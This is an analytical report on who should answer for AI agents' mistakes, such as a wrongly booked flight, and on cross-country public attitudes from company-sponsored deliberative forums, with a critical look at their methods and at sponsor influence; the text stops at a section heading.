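Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday. A Friday ticket costs $320, but the agent buys a nonrefundable Thursday ticket for $300. By the time the traveller notices, the Friday fare has risen to $380. They buy it, and have now spent $680 on a journey that should have cost $320.

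A refund of the Thursday ticket would return $300 and leave the traveller $60 worse off than if the agent had done its job. Full compensation for the financial loss would be $360, which still wouldn't cover the hour they spent sorting it out.

Speed matters too. Some airlines let customers cancel for free within a day of booking. A person who steps in that evening might undo the whole mistake, but one who answers an email three days later can only apologise or pay. The traveller is most likely to notice in time if the agent reports the purchase immediately, with the date at the top.

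Who should bear the $360 depends partly on how the mistake happened.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The traveller wrote "Friday 12 June" and the agent chose Thursday | The builder |
| The traveller wrote "next Friday" and the agent guessed which one | The builder, by making the agent ask, or the traveller, by giving a date |
| The traveller typed the wrong date | The traveller |
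| The airline's page switched to a cheaper day without making this clear | The airline, and perhaps the builder |

A simple rule would make the builder pay in every case. The builder usually has a record of the user's instruction and of what the agent did, so it can often settle a complaint quickly. It can also correct the fault for all its customers at once and spread the cost of mistakes among them. But it would also pay for travellers' typing errors, and for some travellers who changed their minds and blamed the agent. It might then refuse to book nonrefundable tickets, which would deprive careful users of the cheapest fares.

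If the user always pays for an agent's mistake, they bear the loss as if they had booked the wrong day themselves. Users would then have a good reason to write clear instructions and set tight limits. But a traveller who gave the correct date did nothing wrong and can't fix the agent. If they have to check every booking to protect themselves, they lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

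The case for making the airline pay is that it can often undo the mistake most cheaply. If it cancels the Thursday seat weeks ahead and sells it to someone else for $300, the refund costs it almost nothing. An hour before departure, it probably can't resell the seat. But in most of these cases the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered. If airlines had to pay for mistakes made by other companies' software, they might block agents or raise fares, including for people who never use one.

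The airline could cancel the ticket when it expects to resell the seat, and the builder could pay whatever loss remains. The builder could recover the money from the airline if a misleading page caused the error, or refuse to pay if its records show that the traveller typed the wrong date. In most cases, travellers would get a quick refund before anyone had to settle who was to blame. This also fits the finding that people hold builders primarily accountable, which leaves room for others to contribute. However, nobody in the sixth round is reported to have judged an arrangement like this, and the reported choice between builders, users and regulators leaves out merchants such as airlines.

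The "builders" of an agent may also be more than one company. A travel firm might build its agent on a model rented from an AI developer and use a third company to process the payment. The firms behind the industry-wide forum would have different roles in a dispute over an agent's mistake, because Cohere sells models, PayPal handles payments and DoorDash takes orders that an agent might place. People who want "the builders" to answer haven't yet chosen between the developer of a model and the firm that turned it into a product.

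### Malfunction and misuse

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that some Americans in the glasses forum thought users should instead be the ones to answer for misusing their glasses. They therefore thought users should control how they use their glasses in public. Participants made this point in discussion but did not rate it, so it is unclear how many agreed.

This doesn't necessarily contradict blaming builders, because the glasses participants were talking about misuse, such as secretly filming a stranger. The wearer chooses that harm, and the glasses work as intended. But when a user asks for a Friday flight and the agent books one for Thursday, the user hasn't chosen the mistake. Someone could consistently hold the wearer responsible for the filming and the builder responsible for the booking, on the principle that whoever controlled the harmful step should answer for it.

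Users can also misuse an agent. For instance, a traveller might tell an agent to reserve the seats on either side of them under invented names and cancel just before departure. The agent would carry out the instruction perfectly, and the airline would lose the sales. Most of the blame would fall on the traveller, though the airline could reasonably ask why the builder's agent allowed bookings under invented names.

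The published results fit this distinction but don't show that people draw it. The Collective Intelligence Project doesn't report whether its accountability question separated malfunction from misuse, and some participants may want builders to answer for both. The two exercises also involved different people. A better test would be to ask the same people about a misread date, a mistyped date and the invented passengers, and see whether their answers differ.

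Responsibility is harder to assign when the user approved the action. Suppose the agent shows the traveller "Thursday 11 June, $300, nonrefundable" and the traveller taps "yes" without noticing that the date is wrong. The traveller could have caught the mistake, but the agent introduced it. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or refuse every action let through 40% of those that went beyond their instructions. If approval made users liable for the loss, they would pay for many mistakes they had overlooked, and builders would have a reason to add prompts for their own legal protection.

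A fairer rule might base responsibility on how clearly the prompt showed the problem. A traveller who overlooks a date in large type has a weaker claim than one who would have had to open a second page to find it. The builder would then gain from writing clearer prompts rather than more of them.

### Who should set the rules

Rules made in advance can prevent some of these disputes. American participants in the glasses forum considered who should make those rules in three settings. They rated each option separately, so the percentages in a column add up to more than 100.

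| American support after deliberation | In public | At work or school | In private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide for themselves | 67.9% | 49.4% | 83.5% |
| The workplace or school decides | not asked | 80.4% | not asked |
| Governments decide | 38.9% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| Companies decide | 23.9% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| The AI assistant decides | 19.6% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| There are no rules | 24.3% | 17.4% | 45.4% |

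Participants wanted users to decide at home, and employers and schools to decide on their own premises. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide rose from 67% to 82% among those who gave a rating, and the average rating rose from 6.5 to 7.8. According to the Stanford lab, participants worried about students cheating and about privacy and data security at work.

Nobody is in charge of a public street in the same way, and opinions about it were less consistent. About two-thirds wanted people to decide for themselves "based on social norms and expectations", yet 64.5% opposed having no rules, so at least 32% must have held both views. They may have wanted wearers to make everyday choices within some basic limits, but participants distrusted the government's motives and competence. When discussing private settings, many participants called for companies and governments to set basic privacy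 protections, particularly on consent to recording, though several feared that companies or the government would use the footage to watch people.

Support for letting the AI assistant decide was low in every setting. Participants may have doubted its judgement, but there is also a practical objection. Software can't pay for a ticket or a fine, so even if it made the rules, a person or company would have to answer for the results.

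For errands, the results suggest that an employer should decide what an agent may book for a business trip, and the traveller should decide for a holiday. Under the principle of control, the employer would then pay for a bad booking caused by its own rules. This extends the findings, since participants were judging where people may use glasses, and a purchase doesn't happen in a place in the same sense.

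### Decisions about people and the current law

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a separate Deliberative Poll, held in October 2025, that also covered responsibility for AI's errors. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed Colorado's 2024 AI law, including the legal duties of developers and of deployers (the organisations that use a system).

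That law covered automated decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. According to the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2025), the law required businesses to notify people, assess whether a system would violate their civil rights, and let them correct errors and appeal. Developers had to supply the information that businesses needed to do this. People could also have a human review decisions that went against them.

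These remedies resemble the demand for a person to step in, but the person harmed is in a different position. A traveller chooses an agent, instructs it and can stop using it. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no such control, and needs the employer to look at the application again rather than a refund. Opinions on who should answer for such decisions therefore don't simply apply to agents that run errands.

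Colorado replaced the law weeks before it was due to take effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the original imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, while the replacement focuses on transparency and disclosure. The new version retains human review, but Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* reports that businesses must grant it only when commercially reasonable. A large employer that rejects thousands of applicants might argue that such review isn't. Agent companies could make the same argument about staffing a helpline, though in the booking example human help cost only 15 cents per booking.

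Current law gives the Lisbon traveller limited help. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay when a defective product causes injury, damages property or destroys data, even if they weren't careless, but it leaves purely financial losses, such as a wasted ticket, to other laws. Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Argento, Gordon and Wang explain in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers* that it divides liability between developers and employers according to fault, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the decisions it covers as decisions about an individual, which a mistaken flight purchase is not. Colorado has also adopted the Uniform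 Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The traveller may therefore be bound to the airline, and whether the builder owes them anything will depend largely on the builder's terms of service and on general contract and consumer law.

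## How comfort with delegation differs between countries

Opinions about agents vary by country, as does legal protection against their mistakes. The widest comparison available covers attitudes to AI in general. Participants in Meta's forums rated how positively AI affected their everyday lives, work and personal lives. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combined the three answers into a single measure of how many people thought AI was good for them.

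| Country | Forum | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2024, agents | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| Turkey | 2024, agents | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024, agents | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| India | 2024, agents | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.8 |
| India | 2025, glasses | 77.7% | 82.3% | +4.6 |
| South Africa | 2024, agents | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| Brazil | 2023, chatbots | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
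| Spain | 2023, chatbots | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| Germany | 2023, chatbots | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| United States | 2023, chatbots | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| United States | 2025, glasses | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The gap between Nigeria and South Africa grew from 14.5 points to 24.9 during deliberation, because opinion improved considerably in Nigeria and hardly changed in South Africa. The lab's table omits "don't know" answers, so part of any rise may come from people who were undecided at first.

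The lab's American report puts the fall in the United States between 2023 and 2025 at 9.7 points, but the figures after deliberation, 54.4% and 47.2%, differ by 7.2 points. It also attributes the 47.2% to the industry-wide forum, although its list of events names the glasses forum. Before deliberation, the fall was larger, from 49.8% to 38.2%. That 11.6-point fall is probably the better guide to how American opinion changed, because the two groups spent hours discussing different products before the post-deliberation surveys.

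People can think well of AI and still be unwilling to delegate to it. Someone who is grateful for a chatbot that explains their child's homework may still refuse to let an agent pay for anything. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Accenture whose headline finding was that 74% trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend. But only one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval.

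Enthusiasm can also grow alongside worry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%. Nervousness rose most sharply in India, yet by the end of each of the two Indian forums, more than eight in ten participants thought AI was good for them.

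### Agents in the five countries of 2024

The 2024 forum is the best source on AI agents specifically. Meta and Stanford's main summaries cover all five countries together, but four conference abstracts describe individual countries. Only the abstract on Nigeria and South Africa gives levels of support.

In *Comparing African Voices on AI*, Tsoi found that 92% of Nigerians agreed that agents completing tasks autonomously would save users time. South Africans were less enthusiastic about autonomy. However, a person could agree that autonomous agents would save time and still want to approve every purchase.

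Memory is close to delegation because an agent that remembers a preference can act on it without asking again. After deliberation, 82.8% of Nigerian and 58.1% of South African participants supported agents remembering past behaviour or preferences by default. Among Nigerians, 90.9% supported letting users select and update what agents remember, so at least 73.7% must have supported both. South Africans also supported user settings. The two countries differed more over whether agents should remember by default than over whether users should control that memory.

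Serban found that support in India grew most (17.9%) for letting users select and update memory settings. Support for agents that proactively nudge users also grew, but support for autonomous agents fell when transparency was not guaranteed.

There is less evidence from the other two countries. Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* reports that Turkish participants generally supported agents completing tasks autonomously to save time, but this was before they deliberated. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* has more information on relationships than on errands. In both countries, support for agents helping with a relationship without the other person's knowledge fell during the event.

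Men in Turkey and Saudi Arabia favoured many proposals more than women did. In Turkey, these included agents that remember past behaviour and agents that prompt users without being asked. Serban found no such difference in India, and Stanford CDDRL concluded that gender was neither a significant nor a consistent influence across the proposals. These findings are compatible, since a difference in two countries can disappear in a summary of all five.

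### India and the United States

The industry-wide forum has the same problem. The summaries by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta combine American and Indian participants and give no separate figures for delegation. Stanford offers a full briefing on request.

A single figure for both countries could be misleading. In the glasses forum, 46.0% of Americans and 76.1% of Indians supported glasses that ask before recording. The midpoint, 61%, would suggest moderate support, which neither country showed.

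The detailed comparison therefore has to come from the glasses forum, even though recording people is different from having an agent book a flight. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* stresses that people in both countries wanted control over data collection but differed on government and institutional oversight. The figures are in the national reports.

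| Support after deliberation | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide alone when to record | 39.4% | 16.0% |
| Glasses ask first | 76.1% | 46.0% |
| Wearer gives the order | 81.2% | 85.5% |
| AI assistant decides how people use glasses in public | 50.0% | 19.6% |
| AI assistant decides how people use glasses in private | 41.5% | 16.0% |
| Governments decide in public | 74.1% | 38.9% |
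| Companies decide in public | 53.3% | 23.9% |
| People decide for themselves in public | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| No rules in public | 37.0% | 24.3% |
| Workplaces and schools decide on their premises | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Indian participants were more than twice as likely as Americans to support leaving decisions to the AI, but they favored giving the orders themselves almost as much as Americans did. Participants in both countries ranked the three recording designs in the same order.

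Deliberation also narrowed the gap between the two countries in support for autonomous recording, from 33 percentage points to 23. Among people who gave a rating, support for glasses that decide on their own when to record fell from 54.1% to 39.4% in India and from 21.0% to 16.6% in the United States. Some of the original difference may therefore have reflected first impressions.

The two countries disagreed more about government. Indians' first choice was for the government to set the rules in public, and one participant said it had the "strongest authority". Americans preferred to leave the decision to users, but they were not opposed to institutions in general, since about 80% in both countries wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules on their own premises.

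### Trust in companies and governments

In the sixth Global Dialogues round, the Collective Intelligence Project found that patterns of trust differed by region. Respondents in Asia had relatively high trust in AI companies and less confidence in government. Europeans tended to favour public institutions and regulation. People in Africa and the Middle East tended to have moderate trust in AI and a strong desire for human oversight. North Americans were divided, optimistic about innovation but sceptical about accountability.

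These patterns could affect which safeguards people want. A user who trusts the company behind an agent might accept its promise of a refund, while one who trusts public institutions more might want a regulator to enforce that promise. Someone who mainly wants human oversight may care more about whether a person will look at the problem than about who provides the refund.

But the regional differences may be modest. About one in three respondents in Asia generally trusted AI companies, close to the 34% the project found among all respondents across its 2025 dialogues. Trust in Asia was unusually high only if respondents in the sixth round were less trusting than that overall.

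India also fits the Asian pattern poorly. In the glasses forum, far more Indians wanted governments than companies to decide how people use AI glasses in public. Both findings can be true, because India is only one part of Asia and people can accept a government's authority without trusting it much. Similarly, a single description of Africa covers both Nigeria and South Africa, which were 25 points apart on memory by default.

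The small number of respondents per country is another limitation. The Collective Intelligence Project counted 1,037 participants from around 70 countries in the sixth round, an average of about 15 per country. If half of 15 randomly chosen people gave a certain answer, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way. Since recruitment follows population, the United States and Canada together would have supplied only about 50 people, with a margin of roughly 14 points. The Project describes a later round as "a structured global dialogue — not a nationally representative opinion poll".

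### Letting an agent pay

*Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European consumer research in which people seemed comfortable with advice from AI, but most were not yet ready to give an agent control of their money.

*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. Although 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. They would already have decided to buy, so their discomfort was probably about the card details or the risk of a mistake rather than the agent taking the initiative. SEON has a commercial interest in concern about fraud, but its result is consistent with the forums' finding that people are more cautious about financial tasks.

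Reluctance to let agents handle money appears in both Europe and the United States. The two surveys can't show where it is stronger, because one covered control of someone's money and the other covered completing one purchase, a much narrower power.

### Possible explanations

Experience with AI is a plausible reason for the difference between India and the United States. In the glasses forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that 36.8% of Indian participants used AI tools for work or school for one to three hours a day, while 57.9% of Americans spent no time on them. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) also reports that experience with AI helps predict which consumers will be ready to hand over control first.

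However, being comfortable with AI may lead people to use it, rather than the other way around, and SEON's respondents show that people can use AI regularly and still be uncomfortable with payments. If experience matters, the forums may change opinion by encouraging people to try AI. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% before the 2024 forum to 84% after it.

Indians also expected to gain more from AI glasses. After deliberation, 84.8% thought the glasses would improve their ability to do what they needed to do at work, compared with 35.8% of Americans. People who expect a device to help them earn a living have more reason to tolerate the risk of some unwanted recordings than people who see little use for it.

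Trust in government explains who people want to make the rules better than it explains how much they want AI to do. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reports that Americans had the lowest trust in their government to regulate AI of any country surveyed. This fits their reluctance to let governments decide how people use AI glasses. It could also make them less willing to delegate, if they doubt anybody would help them after a mistake. But Europeans tend to favor public institutions, and most of them were still not ready to let an agent control their money.

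The Indian participants in the glasses forum were also younger and more urban than the Americans. Their average age was 32, compared with 48 for the Americans, and 63.0% lived in urban areas, compared with 33.3%. City living might matter, since 53% of urban respondents in the sixth Global Dialogues round used AI daily, compared with 38% of rural ones.

The mix of urban, suburban and rural participants explains little of the difference between India and the United States in the glasses forum. Before deliberation, urban Americans rated glasses that decide alone 3.92 on average, suburban Americans 3.06 and rural Americans 1.95. If the American sample had had India's mix, its average would have risen from about 3.1 to 3.4. The Indian average was 5.7, so most of the gap would have remained.

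The evidence on age is mixed. The Stanford lab found no statistically significant age differences in either country's glasses forum, but Serban found that age affected opinions in India in 2024. In SEON's survey, millennials were the least likely to be uncomfortable with an agent using their card (34%), followed by the younger Generation Z (47%), Generation X (52%) and baby boomers (65%).

### People who agree with everything

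Some of the difference may come from how people answer surveys. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If acquiescence is more common in one country, people there will appear more supportive of almost any proposal, including proposals that contradict each other.

The glasses results show signs of this. Participants rated five options for who should decide how people use glasses in public: individuals, companies, governments, the AI assistant or nobody. On average, Indians supported 2.9 of the five and Americans supported 1.7. At least 11% of Indians must have supported both letting the government decide and having no rules.

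A rough correction is to compare support for each option with the country's average across all five. The average was 57.2% in India and 34.9% in the United States. Support for letting the AI assistant decide was 7.2 points below average in India and 15.3 points below average in the United States. This correction reduces the gap between the countries from about 30 points to about 8.

The correction may also remove some real differences, because a person could reasonably want governments to ban recording in courtrooms, companies to set safe defaults and users to make the remaining choices. Acquiescence also can't explain why Americans were slightly more supportive than Indians of glasses that record only on the wearer's order, or why Americans distinguished more sharply between giving an order and answering a prompt.

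### Why the countries do not form one ranking

The American figures in the first table come from different years and different discussions than the Nigerian ones, so they are a poor basis for ranking Nigeria at the top and the United States at the bottom. Chang and colleagues point out that even the 2024 forum was five independent deliberations, each with its own sample.

Separate recruitment matters because the people who can join an online forum may represent the population well in one country and poorly in another. Suppose that, in two countries, 80% of people with good internet access and 40% of people without it would welcome agents. In the first country, 90% of people have good access, so 76% of the population would welcome agents. In the second, 45% have good access, so 58% would. Results from a forum that reached only people with good access would show 80% in both countries and hide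 the 18-point difference. Helping people get devices and internet access reduces this problem, but weighting by age, gender and education may not remove the rest.

The 2024 forum ran in four languages, which makes countries harder to compare because a translated phrase such as "complete tasks autonomously" may sound more or less alarming than the original. Groups in each country also heard their own members' arguments, which could lead similar publics to different conclusions.

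Even when a survey asks everyone the same questions at the same time, differences in recruitment can make countries hard to compare. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI* (2026), a survey for Google, covered about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries in September and October 2025. Ipsos interviewed Americans through KnowledgePanel, which it recruits from randomly chosen addresses. Elsewhere, it used online panels that people choose to join and river sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing the web. A difference between Americans and everyone else could therefore partly reflect who was willing to answer.

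Some of the smaller differences between countries could be due to chance. Nigeria and Turkey differed by 0.9 points on AI's positive impact, but with about 180 participants per country, the average in the 2024 forum, the difference would need to be about 7 points to stand out from random variation. The gap between Nigeria and South Africa on memory by default was 24.7 points, well above the 9 or so that chance could easily produce. Differences in recruitment or survey habits could still have exaggerated that gap, but they would have to be very large to account for all of it.

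## How much weight the findings can bear

Companies backed all four Deliberative Polls, so anyone relying on the results has to consider the companies' influence as well as the usual sampling problems. Unlike chance error, the influence of a company that pays for a forum, picks its subject and decides afterwards what to do with the answers has no margin that anyone can calculate.

### The organisers' case

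James Fishkin and Alice Siu, who run the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, think a representative sample of people, given vetted material and competing experts, can reach informed opinions that an ordinary poll would miss. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) argues that without public involvement, small groups inside companies set the rules for AI behind closed doors, where competition and blind spots lead even well-meaning firms astray. In her experience organising hundreds of deliberative polls, deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh tradeoffs.

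The answers to the knowledge questions partly support this. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that the share of Americans in the glasses forum who could pick an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what an AI "hallucination" is rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But only 13.4% could say afterwards what data language models use, compared with 12.0% before. Participants learned more about what the terms mean than about how the systems work. That may be enough to decide whether an agent should ask before it pays, but it is a weaker basis for judging how safely a device could decide things by itself.

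Opinions that don't change during deliberation can still be informed. Chang and colleagues point out that participants who kept their views had also heard the arguments against them. Before the 2023 forum's weekend of discussion, for example, 51.1% of Americans supported AI help with human relationships only if the other person knows, and 52.1% did afterward.

The claim that the samples represent the public is harder to accept in full. About 60% of the 2023 participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, though ChatGPT was less than a year old. People curious about AI were probably more willing to spend a weekend discussing it, and weighting by age, gender and education doesn't correct for curiosity. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users held similar views, but where they differed, non-users were generally more cautious. If the forums drew too many users, the wider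 public probably wants somewhat more caution than the published figures indicate.

### Who sets the questions

In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, the outside researchers Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine the purpose, design and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. The main objection to such projects is that a sponsor can shape the result without changing participants' answers, by choosing the subject, limiting the options and ignoring any conclusion it dislikes.

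Meta had a great deal of this control in its 2022 pilot on climate misinformation. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reports that about 250 people learned about the issue over two weekends, and that Facebook then gave them a set of possible solutions to vote on. The company told Platformer that all three groups had reached a similar consensus but would not say what they had decided.

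The later forums are much more open, since Stanford runs them and publishes the results, but Meta still has a say in what they discuss. It chose the four countries for 2023 and develops the briefing material with Stanford and other outside experts. It considers a topic suitable only if it is significant, difficult and broad, meaning that it affects "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Under that rule, a forum can discuss how agents in general should remember their users, but is unlikely to discuss whether Meta should withdraw a particular agent.

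The guiding questions also favour having agents. In 2024, participants considered how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, which assumes that they should. The industry-wide forum asked where users see the most value in agents, but not where they see the most harm. Participants could still rate any proposal at zero, but rejecting several designs one by one expresses opposition less clearly than choosing to have no such product, and participants can't make that choice if it isn't listed.

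In the American glasses forum, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, although more than 90% agreed that it gave everyone the opportunity to take part. The platform prompts groups to discuss arguments they have neglected, which can feel like steering even if it treats both sides equally.

The results on glasses suggest that Meta, which sells AI glasses, did not control the answers. After deliberation, 72.7% of American participants opposed glasses that decide on their own when to record, and 63.2% opposed letting companies decide how people use the glasses in public. Meta's influence is more likely to show in what the forum left out, such as standing rules that a wearer might set in advance.

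### Did deliberation change people's minds?

For the 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues published a full comparison between participants and the control group. The participants' change minus the controls' change (the difference in differences) measures the forum's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum.

The subtraction can lead to a completely different conclusion. The next table shows ratings of a proposal that chatbots should use people's emotional cues to support them, but only if the user is informed. The controls' change is recalculated from the other two rows.

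| Change in average rating, 2023 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.12 |
| Controls | +0.49 | −0.22 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| Difference in differences | −0.01 | +0.62 | +0.61 | +0.15 |

Support for the idea rose by a statistically significant amount among Brazilian participants, but so did support in the Brazilian control group, which held no discussions. The rise therefore can't be attributed to the forum. In Germany, support fell in the control group, so the estimated effect of the forum is larger than the change among participants.

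Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries, 144 comparisons in all. Thirty were statistically significant: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, about seven would have been significant by chance. Deliberation almost certainly changed some opinions, but four in five comparisons showed no clear effect, and a few of the thirty significant results are probably flukes. The American total is weak evidence by itself. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least four significant results out of 36 about one time in ten.

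The German results have another weakness. Participants and controls there gave significantly different ratings to 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. On romance with chatbots, for instance, German participants started at 3.77 and controls at 4.83. The assumption that both groups would have changed alike without deliberation is less safe when they started so far apart. Five of Germany's eight significant effects concern proposals with such a gap, and all five gaps shrank. Deliberation may have narrowed them, or one group may have given unusual answers the first time and more typical ones the second.

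The most convincing effects concern memory, which matters a great deal for agents. Compared with controls, participants in all four countries became less favourable to chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. The drop was 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States, 0.49 in Spain and 0.46 in Germany. Participants also became 0.33 to 0.99 points more favourable to using past conversations if users are informed and can see and delete their history. Both effects were statistically significant everywhere except Germany, and chance would rarely produce the same pattern in four separate samples.

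There is less evidence about what caused the shifts in opinion at the later forums. The Stanford lab's report on the American glasses forum compares participants with controls only before the event, when participants were slightly more opposed to letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses at work, at school or in private. For the 2024 forum, Stanford CDDRL reports that participants and controls had similar demographics and attitudes toward AI. Its summary describes how participants' views changed, such as their declining belief that proactive agents are intrusive, but doesn't compare these changes with those among controls. The Brazilian case is a reason to be careful with figures like these.

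### The effect of "if the user is informed"

Many of the most popular proposals include a condition. In 2023, participants rated three versions of a proposal that chatbots should use past conversations to offer the best experience. These are their average ratings before deliberation.

| Version of the proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 5.08 | 4.14 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
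| If the user is informed | 7.88 | 7.35 | 7.17 | 6.87 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 7.95 | 7.60 | 7.32 | 6.98 |

Informing the user raised the rating by 1.8 to 3.2 points. The right to see and delete the history, a much stronger protection, added at most a quarter of a point. So people seem at first to have responded mainly to the reassurance of being told.

Deliberation appears to have made participants more discerning. Compared with the control groups, it widened the gap between the last two versions by 0.5 to 0.7 points in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and by 0.1 in Spain. Chang and colleagues did not test that difference directly, but it is consistent with discussion helping people tell a notice from a control they can use.

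On human-like design, the forum asked about chatbots in general as well as about informed and uninformed users. Support was 8 to 18 points higher for the version with informed users than for the general question, and 25 to 35 points lower for the version with uninformed users. Most of the gap between the informed and uninformed versions therefore came from people's dislike of secrecy. The comparison is rough because the general question was worded differently and left out the phrase "as humanlike as possible".

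Requiring that users be informed didn't make every proposal acceptable, since only about 37% in each country would let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. Participants evidently read the whole sentence, and the results support the view that people care about being informed.

The majorities for human-like chatbots "if the user is informed" are poor evidence for a product that meets this condition only technically. Suppose a company adds a human-like voice to its booking agent and mentions this on page 14 of its terms of service. It could cite those majorities, but the people in them probably imagined being told in a way they would notice. Siu sums up the forums by saying people are open to various uses of chatbots as long as they are "properly informed", and companies and users may disagree about what that requires.

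Participants also gave up nothing by asking for these conditions. Few people at the 2023 forum wanted a reminder with every response, which would slow down or clutter each conversation. A stricter test would attach a drawback to each safeguard and give different people different versions. For example, some could rate an agent that asks before every payment, while others rate one that asks and also takes an hour longer to finish. Comparing their ratings would show how much people value the safeguard itself.

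### What the companies did with the results

In April 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta would use a web page, updated throughout the year, to disclose more about how it was acting on forum results. The lab also planned calls with past participants to tell them what Meta had done in response, and Meta agreed to support independent researchers studying the data.

As of June 2026, the only product change Meta listed on its main page about the forums was the addition of mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for creators on its Horizon virtual worlds. That change followed the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, which was not about agents. Meta's separate pages on the 2024 forum and the industry-wide forum, both updated in March 2026, describe findings and link to Stanford's reports but list no changes to any agent.

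Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 has one sentence on the forums, about how they gathered views on the future of AI agents and their governance. The report is much more specific about the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts. After one of the Board's recommendations, Meta began giving users more detailed notice when it restricts their posts because a government has reported them as illegal. The report also says Meta notified users about enforcement 9% more often on Facebook and 16% more often on Instagram between early 2024 and early 2025.

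The Board has the advantage of making specific recommendations, so Meta can say whether it followed them. A finding such as "participants favoured transparency" gives a product team much less to act on. A forum could end with a few concrete requests, such as showing users a list of everything the agent remembers, and the sponsor could publish a reply to each.

The lack of a named change doesn't prove that the forums had no influence. Meta says the forums often deal with long-term questions, so the results may affect several decisions over time. A designer may also have dropped a bad idea after reading the findings, without anyone outside the company knowing. But outsiders can't credit Meta with changes they can't see. Before it published the 2023 results, Meta told Democracy Technologies that it was still working out how to bring such input into its system but that "the commitment is very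 real". More than two years later, its forum pages named no chatbot, agent or pair of glasses that had changed because of the public's input.

Participants' influence is also hard to detect when they tell a company what it already believed. After the industry-wide forum, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. She may have been sincere, but only a sponsor following a finding it disliked would show that participants had any power.

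Companies might benefit from a forum even if they ignore its conclusions, because people who are consulted may trust the company more. Kim, Dale and Tsoir, in *Rebuilding Trust*, use the 2023 forum's data to test whether deliberation changed trust in the sponsor, and note that earlier research on such events found mixed results. If trust does rise, participants deserve to see what they got in return. Siu writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create frameworks that encourage companies to deliberate with the public.

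### A finding that disappeared from a summary

The April 2025 announcement listed four key findings from the 2024 forum: support for agents that remember earlier conversations, for cultural tailoring, for human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and for transparency and user control across all topics.

On its page about the forum, as updated in March 2026, Meta lists only personalisation and localisation. It omits the support for human-like agents, although the announcement had named human-like AI as one of the forum's two example subjects. The general preference for transparency and control now appears only as a condition on memory. Meta says the results broadly suggest that the public in these countries supports "a vision for personalized AI", and connects them with its plans for "personal superintelligence".

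Readers who see only Meta's page would get a narrower account of the forum, one that closely fits the company's product plans. They wouldn't learn that participants discussed whether agents should seem human, or what they concluded.

Meta links to Stanford's full report from the same page, and the original announcement is still public, so it would be unfair to say that Meta concealed the finding. Support for human-like agents also isn't obviously embarrassing to a company that makes them. Meta may have shortened the list for space or become wary of the subject. On memory, its page is stricter than the announcement, because it makes transparency and user controls a requirement. A single case can't establish that Meta regularly drops awkward findings, but it is a good reason to check a sponsor's summary against the organisers' report before quoting it.

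### The limits of the Global Dialogues

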